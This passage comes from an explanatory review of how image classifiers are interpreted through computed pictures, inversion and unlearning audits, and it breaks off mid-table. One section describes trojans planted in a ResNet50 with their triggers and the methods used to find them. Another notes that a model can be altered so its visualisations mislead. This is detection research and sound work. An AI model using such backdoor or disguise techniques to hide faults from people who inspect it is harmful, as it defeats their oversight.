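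The lists from step 3 lie near the boundaries between classes. Dehghani and colleagues don't assume that they resemble the features of real images, and most of them probably don't correspond to any image. To raise the deleted class's scores, they only have to point in roughly the right direction. If $m$ is the average of the relabelled lists, a training step adds about $\eta m$ to the deleted class's weights, where $\eta$ depends on the step size. The class score of a photograph with features $z$ then changes by $\eta\, m \cdot z$, which is positive when the angle between $m$ and $z$ is less than 90°. If the photographs of the deleted class form a tight cluster, their scores rise together.

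The table gives ResNet-18's average accuracy on the deleted class when each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is deleted in turn. Bad Teacher trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the images to be forgotten. SalUn and DELETE are other recent methods.

| Model | After deletion | After the attack with five real images | After the source-free audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
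| SCRUB | 0.0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 70.9% | 96.2% |

In the most striking case, the audit raised accuracy on class 7 (horses) from 0.0% to 99.8% after the class had been deleted with Bad Teacher. A plot of the features showed the horse photographs still packed closely together. After deletion with another method, Negative Gradient+, they were scattered among the other classes, and the audit raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 11.0%.

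A last layer could also "recover" a class by assigning far too many photographs to it. Dehghani and colleagues therefore combine two numbers into a relearning score:

$$RS = \frac{2R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

Here $R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the deleted class, and $R_r$ is 1 minus the loss in accuracy on the remaining classes. For class 7 the score was 0.95, which implies that recovering it lowered accuracy on the other classes by roughly nine percentage points.

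The first row of the table matters most for interpretation because a model that had never trained on the class still went from 0% to 32.7%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figure was 46.7%. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's score from the altered model's. The largest excess was 0.77 for Bad Teacher and 0.75 for DELETE, but only 0.12 for SCRUB. The researchers state that relearning does not prove that a model memorised the training images.

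This audit finds little trace of the deleted class in SCRUB models, although a linear probe recognised 74.8% of the deleted class in the other group's SCRUB models. Each group trained its own models, which may explain some of the difference. A probe also learns from real labelled images of the class, so it can detect information that the audit misses.

### Recognising a class that was never there

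In *Forgotten but Recognizable* (November 2026), Cai, Kim and Joo tested models retrained on only the remaining classes by fitting a new linear probe to each, using labelled images of all classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 75.5% of the test images from classes the network had never trained on. With a randomly initialised network it recognised 4.6%, so this recognition came mostly from what the network had learned about other classes. The probe generally recognised more of these images when the network was more accurate.

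For example, suppose a network has learned a feature for stripes from tigers and another for hooves from horses. Tigers have the features (1, 0), horses (0, 1) and zebras (1, 1). A new probe that adds the two features and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive score only to zebras, although the network never trained on a zebra. In a real case, Cai and colleagues took a network retrained without pianos and found that the five training shapes whose features were closest to a piano's were all pianos.

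Averaged over 21 settings, the probe recognised 80.1% of the deleted classes in the original models and 78.4% in the retrained ones. The averages understate the effect of retraining because 12 of the settings took their features from a ready-made network that stayed fixed. In those settings, retraining changed only the last layer and could not have affected the probe. In the other nine, the average gap must have been about 4 percentage points, which is still small.

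The gap was larger for object detection. After five classes were deleted from a detector trained on PASCAL photographs, a new classifier reached an average precision of 63% on those classes using features from the original detector and 40% using features from the retrained one. Deleting a class from a detector makes objects of that class count as background, so retraining may have taught the network to ignore them.

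The retrained figure for CIFAR-100 is also well above the 45.1% that *Erased, but Not Gone* reports for CIFAR-10. Telling dozens of classes apart probably requires more varied features than telling nine apart, and these features can also help distinguish a class outside the training set. The two groups also trained their probes differently.

Recovering a class therefore does not prove that the model was trained on it. Cai and colleagues conclude that making a class unrecognisable requires changing the features themselves. One version of their method moves the features of a deleted class onto those of the remaining classes, after which a linear probe recognised only 0.04% of the deleted images. But far more would be recoverable from a model that never saw the class, so an operator may have to choose between making a class unrecognisable and matching a model that never trained on it.

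### If the picture is recognisable

A recognisable picture computed from the deleted class's own score, with a simple image prior, is good evidence that the score still responds to what the class looks like. In the comparisons on digits, models retrained without the class gave no such picture, so an altered model that gives one does not behave like its retrained reference, and the deletion is incomplete. Zero accuracy on the class does not show otherwise, since lowering the class's bias is enough to produce it.

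A recognisable picture is weaker evidence about how the model learned the class. A student network can learn a class from a teacher without training on images of it, as the panda pictures showed, so the picture cannot establish whether the model's developers used such images. It also does not show that the model stored a particular photograph, since inversion tends to produce an average of a class's features. If the class is one person's face, that average can still reveal what the person looks like.

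If researchers fit a new probe and compute the picture from its score, they can no longer conclude even that the deletion was incomplete. The zebra probe might well yield a striped animal with hooves. To draw that conclusion, they would have to compute a picture the same way from a retrained model and find that it was clearly worse.

### If the picture is unrecognisable

A random pattern can count as evidence that a class has been removed only if the same search produces recognisable pictures of that class from the original model and of the remaining classes from the altered model. The search used by Zheng and colleagues would fail this check because it produced noise for everything.

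If the search passes, the pattern is evidence that the class score no longer responds to the look of the class. A change to the last layer is enough to cause this, so the pattern doesn't show that the hidden representation has lost the class. Testing that requires fitting the same probe to the altered model and to a model retrained without the class, then comparing the results. Against the retrained reference of 45.1% on CIFAR-10, an altered model at 90% has clearly kept something from its training on the class. If the altered model is at 45%, it may have kept only what it would have learned from the other nine classes, which can still be a good deal.

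## Does the image show how the network treats photographs?

A class visualisation and a photograph can get the same class score for different reasons. If the picture computed for "airplane" gets its score from fine patterns that no photograph contains, that picture shows little about how the network recognises airplanes. One needs to know whether the network processes visualisations and photographs similarly before using a visualisation to explain a detection in a photograph.

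### Comparing activations layer by layer

A network that recognises cats may have units that respond to fur, ears or paws. Different photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, and so should a good picture computed from the cat score. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They chose ten classes at random and computed ten pictures for each with the Fourier method.

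At each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, they measured how similar the activations for two images were, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the layer's values in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Pairs of photographs provided the scale:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

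Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between computed pictures and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 in a layer, the similarity would be 0.2.

In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to the pictures computed for it as to photographs of unrelated objects. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

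The difference extended into layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. A difference in only the earliest layers would not matter much, because a picture can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by recomputing the scale with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object much more similarly than a photograph and a computed picture. It therefore treats photographs of an unseen class fairly consistently, so this kind of unfamiliarity cannot explain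 the result. The computed pictures may be much further from ordinary photographs than the NINCO images are.

Differences in layout may explain part of the gap. The largest layer has 802,816 values, the outputs of 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. An eye in the corner of one image and an eye in the centre of another therefore count as a difference. Photographs of one class also vary in layout, but photographers tend to put the object in the middle, while class visualisations often repeat its parts across the whole frame. Comparing responses without regard to position, as VITAL does, would show how much of the gap remains. The test also covered only one network and one way of computing the pictures. VITAL's pictures would probably do better, because VITAL matches the network's responses to photographs.

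A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs, so the test would not show that the cow is irrelevant to that unit.

### Why the last layers agree

The search maximises the class score, so the computed picture has to resemble photographs of the class in the last-layer features that produce a high score. Different outputs from the earlier layers can produce these features. Suppose a late unit adds the outputs of two earlier units, one that detects fur and one that detects a fine striped pattern. If a photograph gives these units the values 2 and 0, and a computed picture gives them 0 and 2, the late unit outputs 2 for both.

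If two inputs produce the same activations at one layer, their activations will also match at later layers. Their activations at earlier layers may still differ, because different inputs can produce the same output, as the image and its negative do in the three-pixel example. The high similarity in the last third of Inception-V1 is therefore compatible with quite different processing in the earlier layers.

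Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while it still classifies photographs almost as before.

### What the highest score reveals about other images

Better methods might produce visualisations that the network treats the same way as photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a perfect visualisation could reveal. They call a visualisation reliable if it lets someone predict the network's output for other images.

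Let $f$ be a class score or the output of another unit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A person sees the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with the exact output for each, and can use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for every other image $x$. The theorem covers three standards of success: predicting the output exactly, predicting it to within a given error, or predicting only whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

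Someone who ignores the two images can guess the value halfway between the highest and lowest outputs and be wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for a black-box function. For any function and any rule, there is another function with the same two images and outputs for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

Google's dumbbells make a simple example. Let $a$ and $b$ measure, from 0 to 1, how clearly an image shows an arm and a dumbbell, and consider two possible scores:

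$$f_1 = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad f_2 = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

Both scores are 1, their maximum, when the arm and the dumbbell are fully visible, and 0, their minimum, when neither is visible. The two visualisations are therefore the same. But the first score is 0.9 for an arm without a dumbbell, and the second is 0.1, so any single prediction for both scores is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the error would be at least 0.49.

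Knowing that $f$ is a neural network does not help, because a large enough network can represent any piecewise linear function, including pairs that share their extremes but differ by the full range in between. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its average error does not help either, since each function in such a pair is the best fit to some set of data.

| What is known about the function | Can one predict its output, exactly or closely? | Can one tell if the output is nearer the highest or lowest value? |
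|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| Its rate of change has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is convex (curves upward everywhere) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
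| It is a weighted sum with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on how fast the score can change helps because images close to the highest-scoring one must also have high scores. For convex functions, the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter.

The row for weighted sums is consistent with the earlier result that the class visualisation of a linear classifier is its rescaled weight vector, because the two constrain the image differently. In the theorem, each input can rise to 1 independently, so the best image is the same whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.9. With the total energy capped at 1, the best values of $a$ and $b$ are (0.99, 0.11) for the first score and (0.11, 0.99) for the second. One picture then shows a bold arm and a faint dumbbell, and the other shows the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularisation could make visualisations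 of such functions reliable.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem shows that a misleading alternative always exists, but not that training would produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily find. How often it does is an open question, and they think answering it would require solving large problems in the theory of learning. Under the theorem, a rule also fails if it is badly wrong about a single image, even if that image is static that no camera would record.

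So the theorem is compatible with experiments in which people use visualisations to predict a unit's response better than chance. Their expectations may happen to fit the particular network, but Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell beforehand whether they will.

Weak evidence suggests that some units are easier to understand because they are closer to linear. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues started activation maximisation from photographs that activated the unit strongly, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be those people had found easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). This relationship was weaker over all 512 steps. A second measure, the distance of the search's path from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability.

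Replacing the computed picture with the highest-scoring real photographs does not avoid the problem, because two functions can share the same ten top photographs and still differ on other images. Images with scores between the extremes do help. In the dumbbell example, a photograph of an arm alone would distinguish the two scores. EnergyDPS's low-activation samples gave similar information by showing a tennis court without a ball.

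### What causes a response and what accompanies it

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which introduced the Fourier method, makes the main argument for computed images. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain many things at once. If they all show a dog's head on a lawn, we cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to the head, the fur or the grass. A search that starts from noise adds a pattern because it raises the activation, so the resulting image separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

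In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) apply this argument to a group of units that respond to curves. They believe their visualisations establish a causal link, because "running it in reverse" produces a curve. They distinguish this from two other claims, that the units respond to many kinds of curve and that they respond only to curves.

This seems right but incomplete. It explains why the dumbbell's arm was informative, but static also causes the class score to rise. Olah and colleagues describe such patterns as a kind of cheating that activates units in ways that do not occur in real life. A computed picture can therefore show something that would raise the score without showing what raised it in a given photograph.

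A single picture may also show only one of several things that activate a unit. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the picture for a unit in GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then computed several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling each other, and some had no eyes. The unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which the first picture alone would not have explained. Another unit responded to the faces of cats and foxes but also to car bodies.

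The penalty pushes the pictures to differ from one another, which can add unrelated details, such as eyes. Photographs show variety without this side effect, and they also show what activates a unit only moderately. Olah and colleagues therefore used both.

The methods can be placed on a spectrum from a search without any prior, which avoids misleading correlations, to real photographs. Image generators are near the photographs on this spectrum, so their pictures are weaker evidence of what causes the network's response.

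### Images that the network treats as the same

Feature inversion looks less exposed to these problems because it matches a whole list of features from a real photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested what such a match implies. In vision science, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network.

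Feather and colleagues used feature inversion to generate images whose activations match a photograph's, starting from random noise and using no image prior. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and if the network assigned the image and the photograph to the same class.

Since a match carries forward, the network also treats the two images alike at every later stage. Its activations at earlier stages generally differ.

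People then sorted the images into 16 categories. In the main experiment, 22 participants saw metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet. A second experiment, with 21 participants, used five networks trained on larger datasets. People usually recognised metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as accurately as they classified the photographs.

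Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on photographs with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect.

Greater robustness to adversarial changes did not fully explain the improvement. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its features, and the other began with filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much easier to recognise, mainly at intermediate stages.

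Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50. Across all the models tested, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. So each network is insensitive to some differences between images that affect both people and other networks.

People might have such peculiarities too. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because computing a person's metamers the same way would require access to their brain activity. *MAME* describes a newer method that searches for human metamers using people's perception as feedback. Feather and colleagues argue that a network's peculiarities are at least avoidable, since changes to its training or design reduce them.

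### What metamers imply for natural-looking inversions

The noise and the photograph have nearly the same late features, so an inversion method could return either. If it returns a clear picture of a flamingo, the prior has excluded the noise. If the picture's own features match the target, it shows that those features are compatible with a flamingo, but not that only flamingos have them.

Feather and colleagues left out priors because they think priors hide how far a network's representation is from human perception. As a check, they added total variation and a limit on pixel values to the search on an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images, but still fewer than when the images were generated without a prior from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

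The noise may not matter much for false alarms, because cameras rarely produce it. But metamers show that a natural-looking inversion alone is not enough to describe what a network represents. They do not show what share of the matching images is unrecognisable, since the search may not sample all of them equally.

Recognisable metamers don't prove that a representation is good either. As Feather and colleagues note, a network that only copied its input would pass their test perfectly.

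### Content from the prior

Any prior determines which image is shown out of those the network treats alike, and readers can mistake the prior's effect for a property of the network. Zhou and colleagues describe a regularised picture as a mixture of what the unit responds to and what the penalty favours.

They also used EnergyDPS to draw pictures for one feature of DINOv3 while adding a second pull towards a fixed text prompt, measured by CLIP. Across four pictures, the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Judging by activation alone, all four illustrated the feature about equally well.

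A prior can also leave things out, as MACO does with unusual spatial frequencies. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may miss patterns that influence the network but do not look natural.

### Decoders that draw what they know

Geoffrey Hinton used an early example of this problem in his teaching slides. A network learned to describe images of handwritten 2s using features that are each on or off, and to reconstruct the images from those features. It reconstructed new 2s well. When it was given other digits, its reconstructions made every one look more like a 2.

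Someone who saw only the reconstruction of a 3 might conclude that the original image contained a 2. This network's features had also been learned from 2s, so either the features or the reconstruction could have caused the error. But a decoder can make the same error even when the features are adequate. It learns which images usually go with which features in its training collection, so images missing from that collection have no influence on its output. In the three-pixel example, a decoder trained only on the first image would draw that image even when the features came from its negative.

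This matters particularly for unseen classes. If neither the classifier nor the decoder was trained on zebras, the decoder may turn the classifier's features for a zebra into a picture of a horse, and the picture won't show whether those features contained information about the stripes.

### Separating the decoder's errors from the classifier's

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, correct for some of these distortions by training a second network as a reference. Their method, ClaDec, works as follows:

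1. Keep the classifier fixed and train a decoder to reconstruct photographs from one of its layers.
2. Build a second network with exactly the same design, but train both halves of it to reconstruct photographs, so that its features do not have to serve classification.
3. For the photograph in question, compare three images: the original, the reconstruction from the classifier's features, and the reconstruction from the reference network.
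4. Attribute a difference from the original to the classifier only if it is missing from the reference reconstruction.

Suppose the photograph shows a red handbag with a thin strap. If both reconstructions lack the strap, the decoder may be unable to draw thin lines. If the bag is red in the reference reconstruction but grey in the other, the classifier's layer has probably lost the colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a similar reference when they let AlexNet's parameters change, but they compared average errors. Schneider and Vlachos compare the reconstructions of each image.

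They also tested whether the reconstructions preserve what matters for classification. The reference network's reconstructions were closer to the original photographs, but new classifiers did better when trained on reconstructions made from the original classifier's features. This suggests that the layer keeps information about the classes but loses other details, and that the decoder's pictures reflect this.

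An extended version trains the decoder to serve two aims:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat X_i)^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}(C(\hat X), Y)$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $\hat X$ its reconstruction, $C$ the classifier and $Y$ the correct class. With $\alpha = 0$, the decoder is trained only to match the photograph. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the classifier assigning the reconstruction to the correct class. Schneider and Vlachos see this as trading a familiar appearance for greater faithfulness to the classifier. For explaining a false alarm, $\alpha = 0$ seems safer, because the second term favours adding anything that raises the correct class's score, including patterns absent from the photograph.

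Comparing a reconstruction with the reference shows what was lost better than it shows what the decoder added. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder coloured grass green from HOG features that contained no colour. A reference network that received the colour photograph would also draw green grass, so the photograph and both reconstructions would agree, and HOG would seem to have preserved the colour. One can test this by changing the photograph so that the decoder's usual output would be wrong, for example by making the grass blue. If the reconstruction from HOG is still green, the colour came from the decoder.

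A related test would help explain the car in the sea water. Vondrick and colleagues presumably learned their dictionary of small pictures from photographs that included cars. One could learn a new dictionary from photographs without cars and invert the patch again. If the result still looked like a car, the resemblance would almost certainly come from the HOG features. If it didn't, the car might have come from the first dictionary, or the second might lack the pieces needed to draw one. Inverting the features of a real car with the second dictionary would help distinguish these explanations.

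## Do people read the images correctly and find known faults with them?

A picture can reflect a network's processing accurately and still mislead the people who look at it. In the HOGgles experiments, people only had to recognise objects in inverted features. To test whether pictures help people understand a network, researchers have asked them to predict its response to new photographs or to identify a fault planted in it.

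### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

If the picture computed for a unit shows fur, a person should expect a photograph of a dog to activate that unit more than a photograph of a car. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using pictures made by the Fourier method. In each question, participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly, nine that activated it as little as possible, and two ImageNet photographs, one from those that activated the unit most and one from those that activated it least. Participants had to choose the photograph that activated the unit more. In other rounds, they saw photographs in place of the computed pictures, or no reference images.

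Ten people familiar with image classifiers answered questions about 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with computed pictures, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with neither. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it 64% of the time with computed pictures and 84% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

In a second experiment, with 23 people and different units, the gap between computed pictures and photographs was wider. Participants who saw the full set of 18 reference images were right 72% of the time with computed pictures and 91% with photographs. With a single reference image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

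Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the reference and test photographs both came from the extremes of the same collection. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for a network's responses to natural images. The computed pictures also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the pictures showed hardly anything meaningful.

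### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If computed pictures separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph will change the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, one with a plain square placed where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit strongly.

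The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of the five main conditions. Participants were right 67% of the time with computed pictures and 60% with no reference images. With photographs, a mixture of photographs and computed pictures, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot, accuracy was 66% to 67%. Two of the researchers answered all the questions and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

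People can beat 50% without any reference images because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is correct 63% of the time. People shown the computed pictures scored only about four points higher than this rule, and not measurably better than people shown photographs.

The squares may have been too crude to reveal a larger benefit. A square that hides a dog's eye also hides much of its face, so knowing that the unit responds to eyes gives little advantage over thinking it responds to faces. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the decisive spot, did not help more. Better pictures may help, since MACO's pictures improved people's predictions in a similar test on class scores, while the Fourier method's did not.

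### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks included newer designs and some trained on 400 million images. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did worse with computed pictures, though better for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. The study had no condition without reference images.

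The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using test photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. People who saw computed pictures did little better than chance on these, and those who saw photographs also did much worse than before. The reference images for a unit therefore gave people some idea of its extremes but little idea of its ordinary behaviour, which fits the theorem that a function's highest and lowest points do not determine the rest.

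These were mostly units inside a network, and many may respond to things people have no name for. A class score is for a named class, so people might do better with class visualisations.

People found the images from VITAL (2025) and EnergyDPS (2026) clearer than older ones, but the studies did not test whether the newer images helped people predict a network's responses more accurately.

### Planting a fault

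When people explain a natural false alarm, it is often impossible to know whether their explanation is complete or even correct. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted their own faults, called *trojans* or backdoors, by training a network to report a chosen class when an image contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers chose the triggers, they knew which answers were right.

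Planted faults also test computed pictures in the situation where photographs are least useful. A collection of photographs can reveal a trigger only if the trigger appears in it, whereas a search that starts from the network could in principle produce the trigger without an example of it.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 by training it for two more rounds on ImageNet with some images altered or relabelled. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

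| Type of trigger | Example | Share of images changed | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face makes the network report "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the scene | Fork gives "cicada" | about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Some patches and styles worked only in images of one class. For example, a strawberry patch made the network classify a red wolf as a goose. The natural objects are the most realistic triggers, because the network learned them much as any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food.

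### Finding the trigger in a picture

Nine methods then produced pictures for each trigger. Four were versions of activation maximisation that differed in whether they visualised the class score or units that contribute to it, and in whether they used the Fourier method or a small network to generate the picture. Most of the others searched for a patch that makes the network assign photographs to the class when pasted into them. In the most successful of these, called robust feature-level adversaries, an image generator produces the patch, so it looks more like a real object. A related method, SNAFUE, searches for natural images whose features resemble such patches and keeps those that are most effective at causing the misclassification.

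For each method, the researchers showed 100 people ten pictures per trigger and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

With the best single method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time on average, which means they knew it about 42% of the time if they guessed whenever they didn't know. The robust adversaries, SNAFUE and one version of class visualisation did best, while the Fourier method was among the worst. No method helped people find the style triggers. People were most accurate when they saw the pictures from all the methods together, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

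A class visualisation can miss a trigger because it searches for whatever raises the class score most. In a network with the fork trigger, both forks and cicadas raise the "cicada" score, so the search could correctly produce a picture of a cicada without revealing the fork. A patch search can avoid this problem by penalising any resemblance to the target class. The image prior evidently matters too, because one version of class visualisation did well while the Fourier version, which maximised the same score, did badly.

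Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Even with this extra help, most methods located the trigger little or no better than a program that only marks edges.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. The list of eight options also made the task easier. Someone investigating a real false alarm has no such list and might not recognise a fork in a picture of tines and a handle.

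### The competition of 2024

The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition set researchers two challenges (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The first was to beat the 49% record on the same 12 triggers. The second was to identify, by any means, four secret triggers in the network, all of them natural objects.

Yun and colleagues set a new record in the first challenge with RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Taking both rounds of tests together, at least some methods had now helped people find every patch and natural object, but the style triggers remained elusive. For the secret triggers, the five entries made these guesses:

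| Reported class | Secret trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

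Some of the wrong guesses may be correct descriptions of other associations. Boxing gloves probably do raise the score for "punching bag", and a barrel looks a lot like a drum. The experimenters know which trigger they planted, but not everything else the network has learned about the class.

Prototype Generation is the closest of these methods to ordinary activation maximisation. It adjusts pixels directly and uses only weak image priors, so that the network processes the resulting pictures more like photographs. Its developers found that maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind the natural features of the class, so they changed the objective, but the natural features still dominated many of the pictures. FEUD searches for a patch, uses CLIP to describe it, and then uses a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.

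TextCAVs, one of the two entries to identify all four triggers, produces no pictures at all. It learns a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the features of the network under study. This turns any word into a direction $v$ in those features, and the program computes how much the class score rises along it:

$$v \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial g(x)}$$

If "carrot" has a high value for the class "drum" in the altered network but not in an ordinary one, it is a good candidate for the trigger. A person can also try words as they come to mind. *TextCAVs* (2024) reports that the method took third place in the competition.

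RFLA-Gen2, the other entry that found all four, also compares the altered network with an unaltered one. This helps to remove the ordinary associations of a class, but it isn't available for a natural fault, because every network trained on the same photographs may have learned the same wrong association.

### From a bird feeder to "hummingbird"

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for natural faults in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, they worked out how the products that make up a class score (each a last-layer feature times its weight) differ among the training photographs of one class. The score then becomes a constant plus one contribution from each component:

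$$s_c(x) = K_c + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

Suppose that "hummingbird" has only two such products, one from features of the bird and one from features of a feeder, and that they vary independently. Their averages over the training photographs are 5 and 1, so the constant is 6. For a photograph of a feeder without a bird, the products are 0 and 4. The bird component contributes −5 and the feeder component +3, so the score is 6 − 5 + 3 = 4, which may still be the highest of any class.

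The real network had 2,048 features. The search for the feeder went as follows:

1. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the program started from plain grey and computed a picture that maximises the component's contribution. It kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently labelled "hummingbird".
2. A person compared each picture with the five training photographs that had the highest contribution from that component, using heat maps to see which parts mattered. One picture showed a feeder and no bird, and the photographs and heat maps agreed with it.
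3. The program ranked nine million photographs from a separate collection by the same component. The researchers checked the top 625 that the network labelled "hummingbird", looking for ones that contained no hummingbird and that three other networks also labelled "hummingbird".
4. They found 77 such photographs.

Many of the 77 showed red flowers instead of feeders. The collection contained few feeders, and parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers. Someone who had seen only the training photographs might have called this component "feeder" and missed the flowers. The researchers then searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for feeders and found photographs that all four networks labelled "hummingbird", although no hummingbird was present. In some, bees were sitting on the feeder. ImageNet has a class for bees, but the feeder influenced the label more than the bees did.

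The full search found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". The first person spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then checked the 337 features initially marked and removed 15.

Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the components and training photographs would in principle be enough to find such features. They used the computed pictures mainly to judge whether a feature could trigger the class by itself. Another group had earlier searched using single features instead of components, enhancing them in existing photographs, and missed the feeder.

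Other generated pictures can help to interpret a suspicious unit. Earlier researchers had labelled one unit as spurious for "fiddler crab". Augustin and colleagues generated pictures that activated it strongly and weakly, and found that it responded to sand.

### Removing the feeder's contribution

If the feeder component causes the false alarm, removing its contribution should lower the score. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with a method called SpuFix, which sets the component's contribution to zero whenever it is positive. In the example with two products, the empty feeder's score falls from 4 to 1.

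To measure the effect across 100 classes, they compared photographs that contained only the spurious feature with photographs of the class itself. The score in the table is the chance that the network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 means the network always ranks the photograph of the class higher.

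| Network | Training images | Original | With SpuFix |
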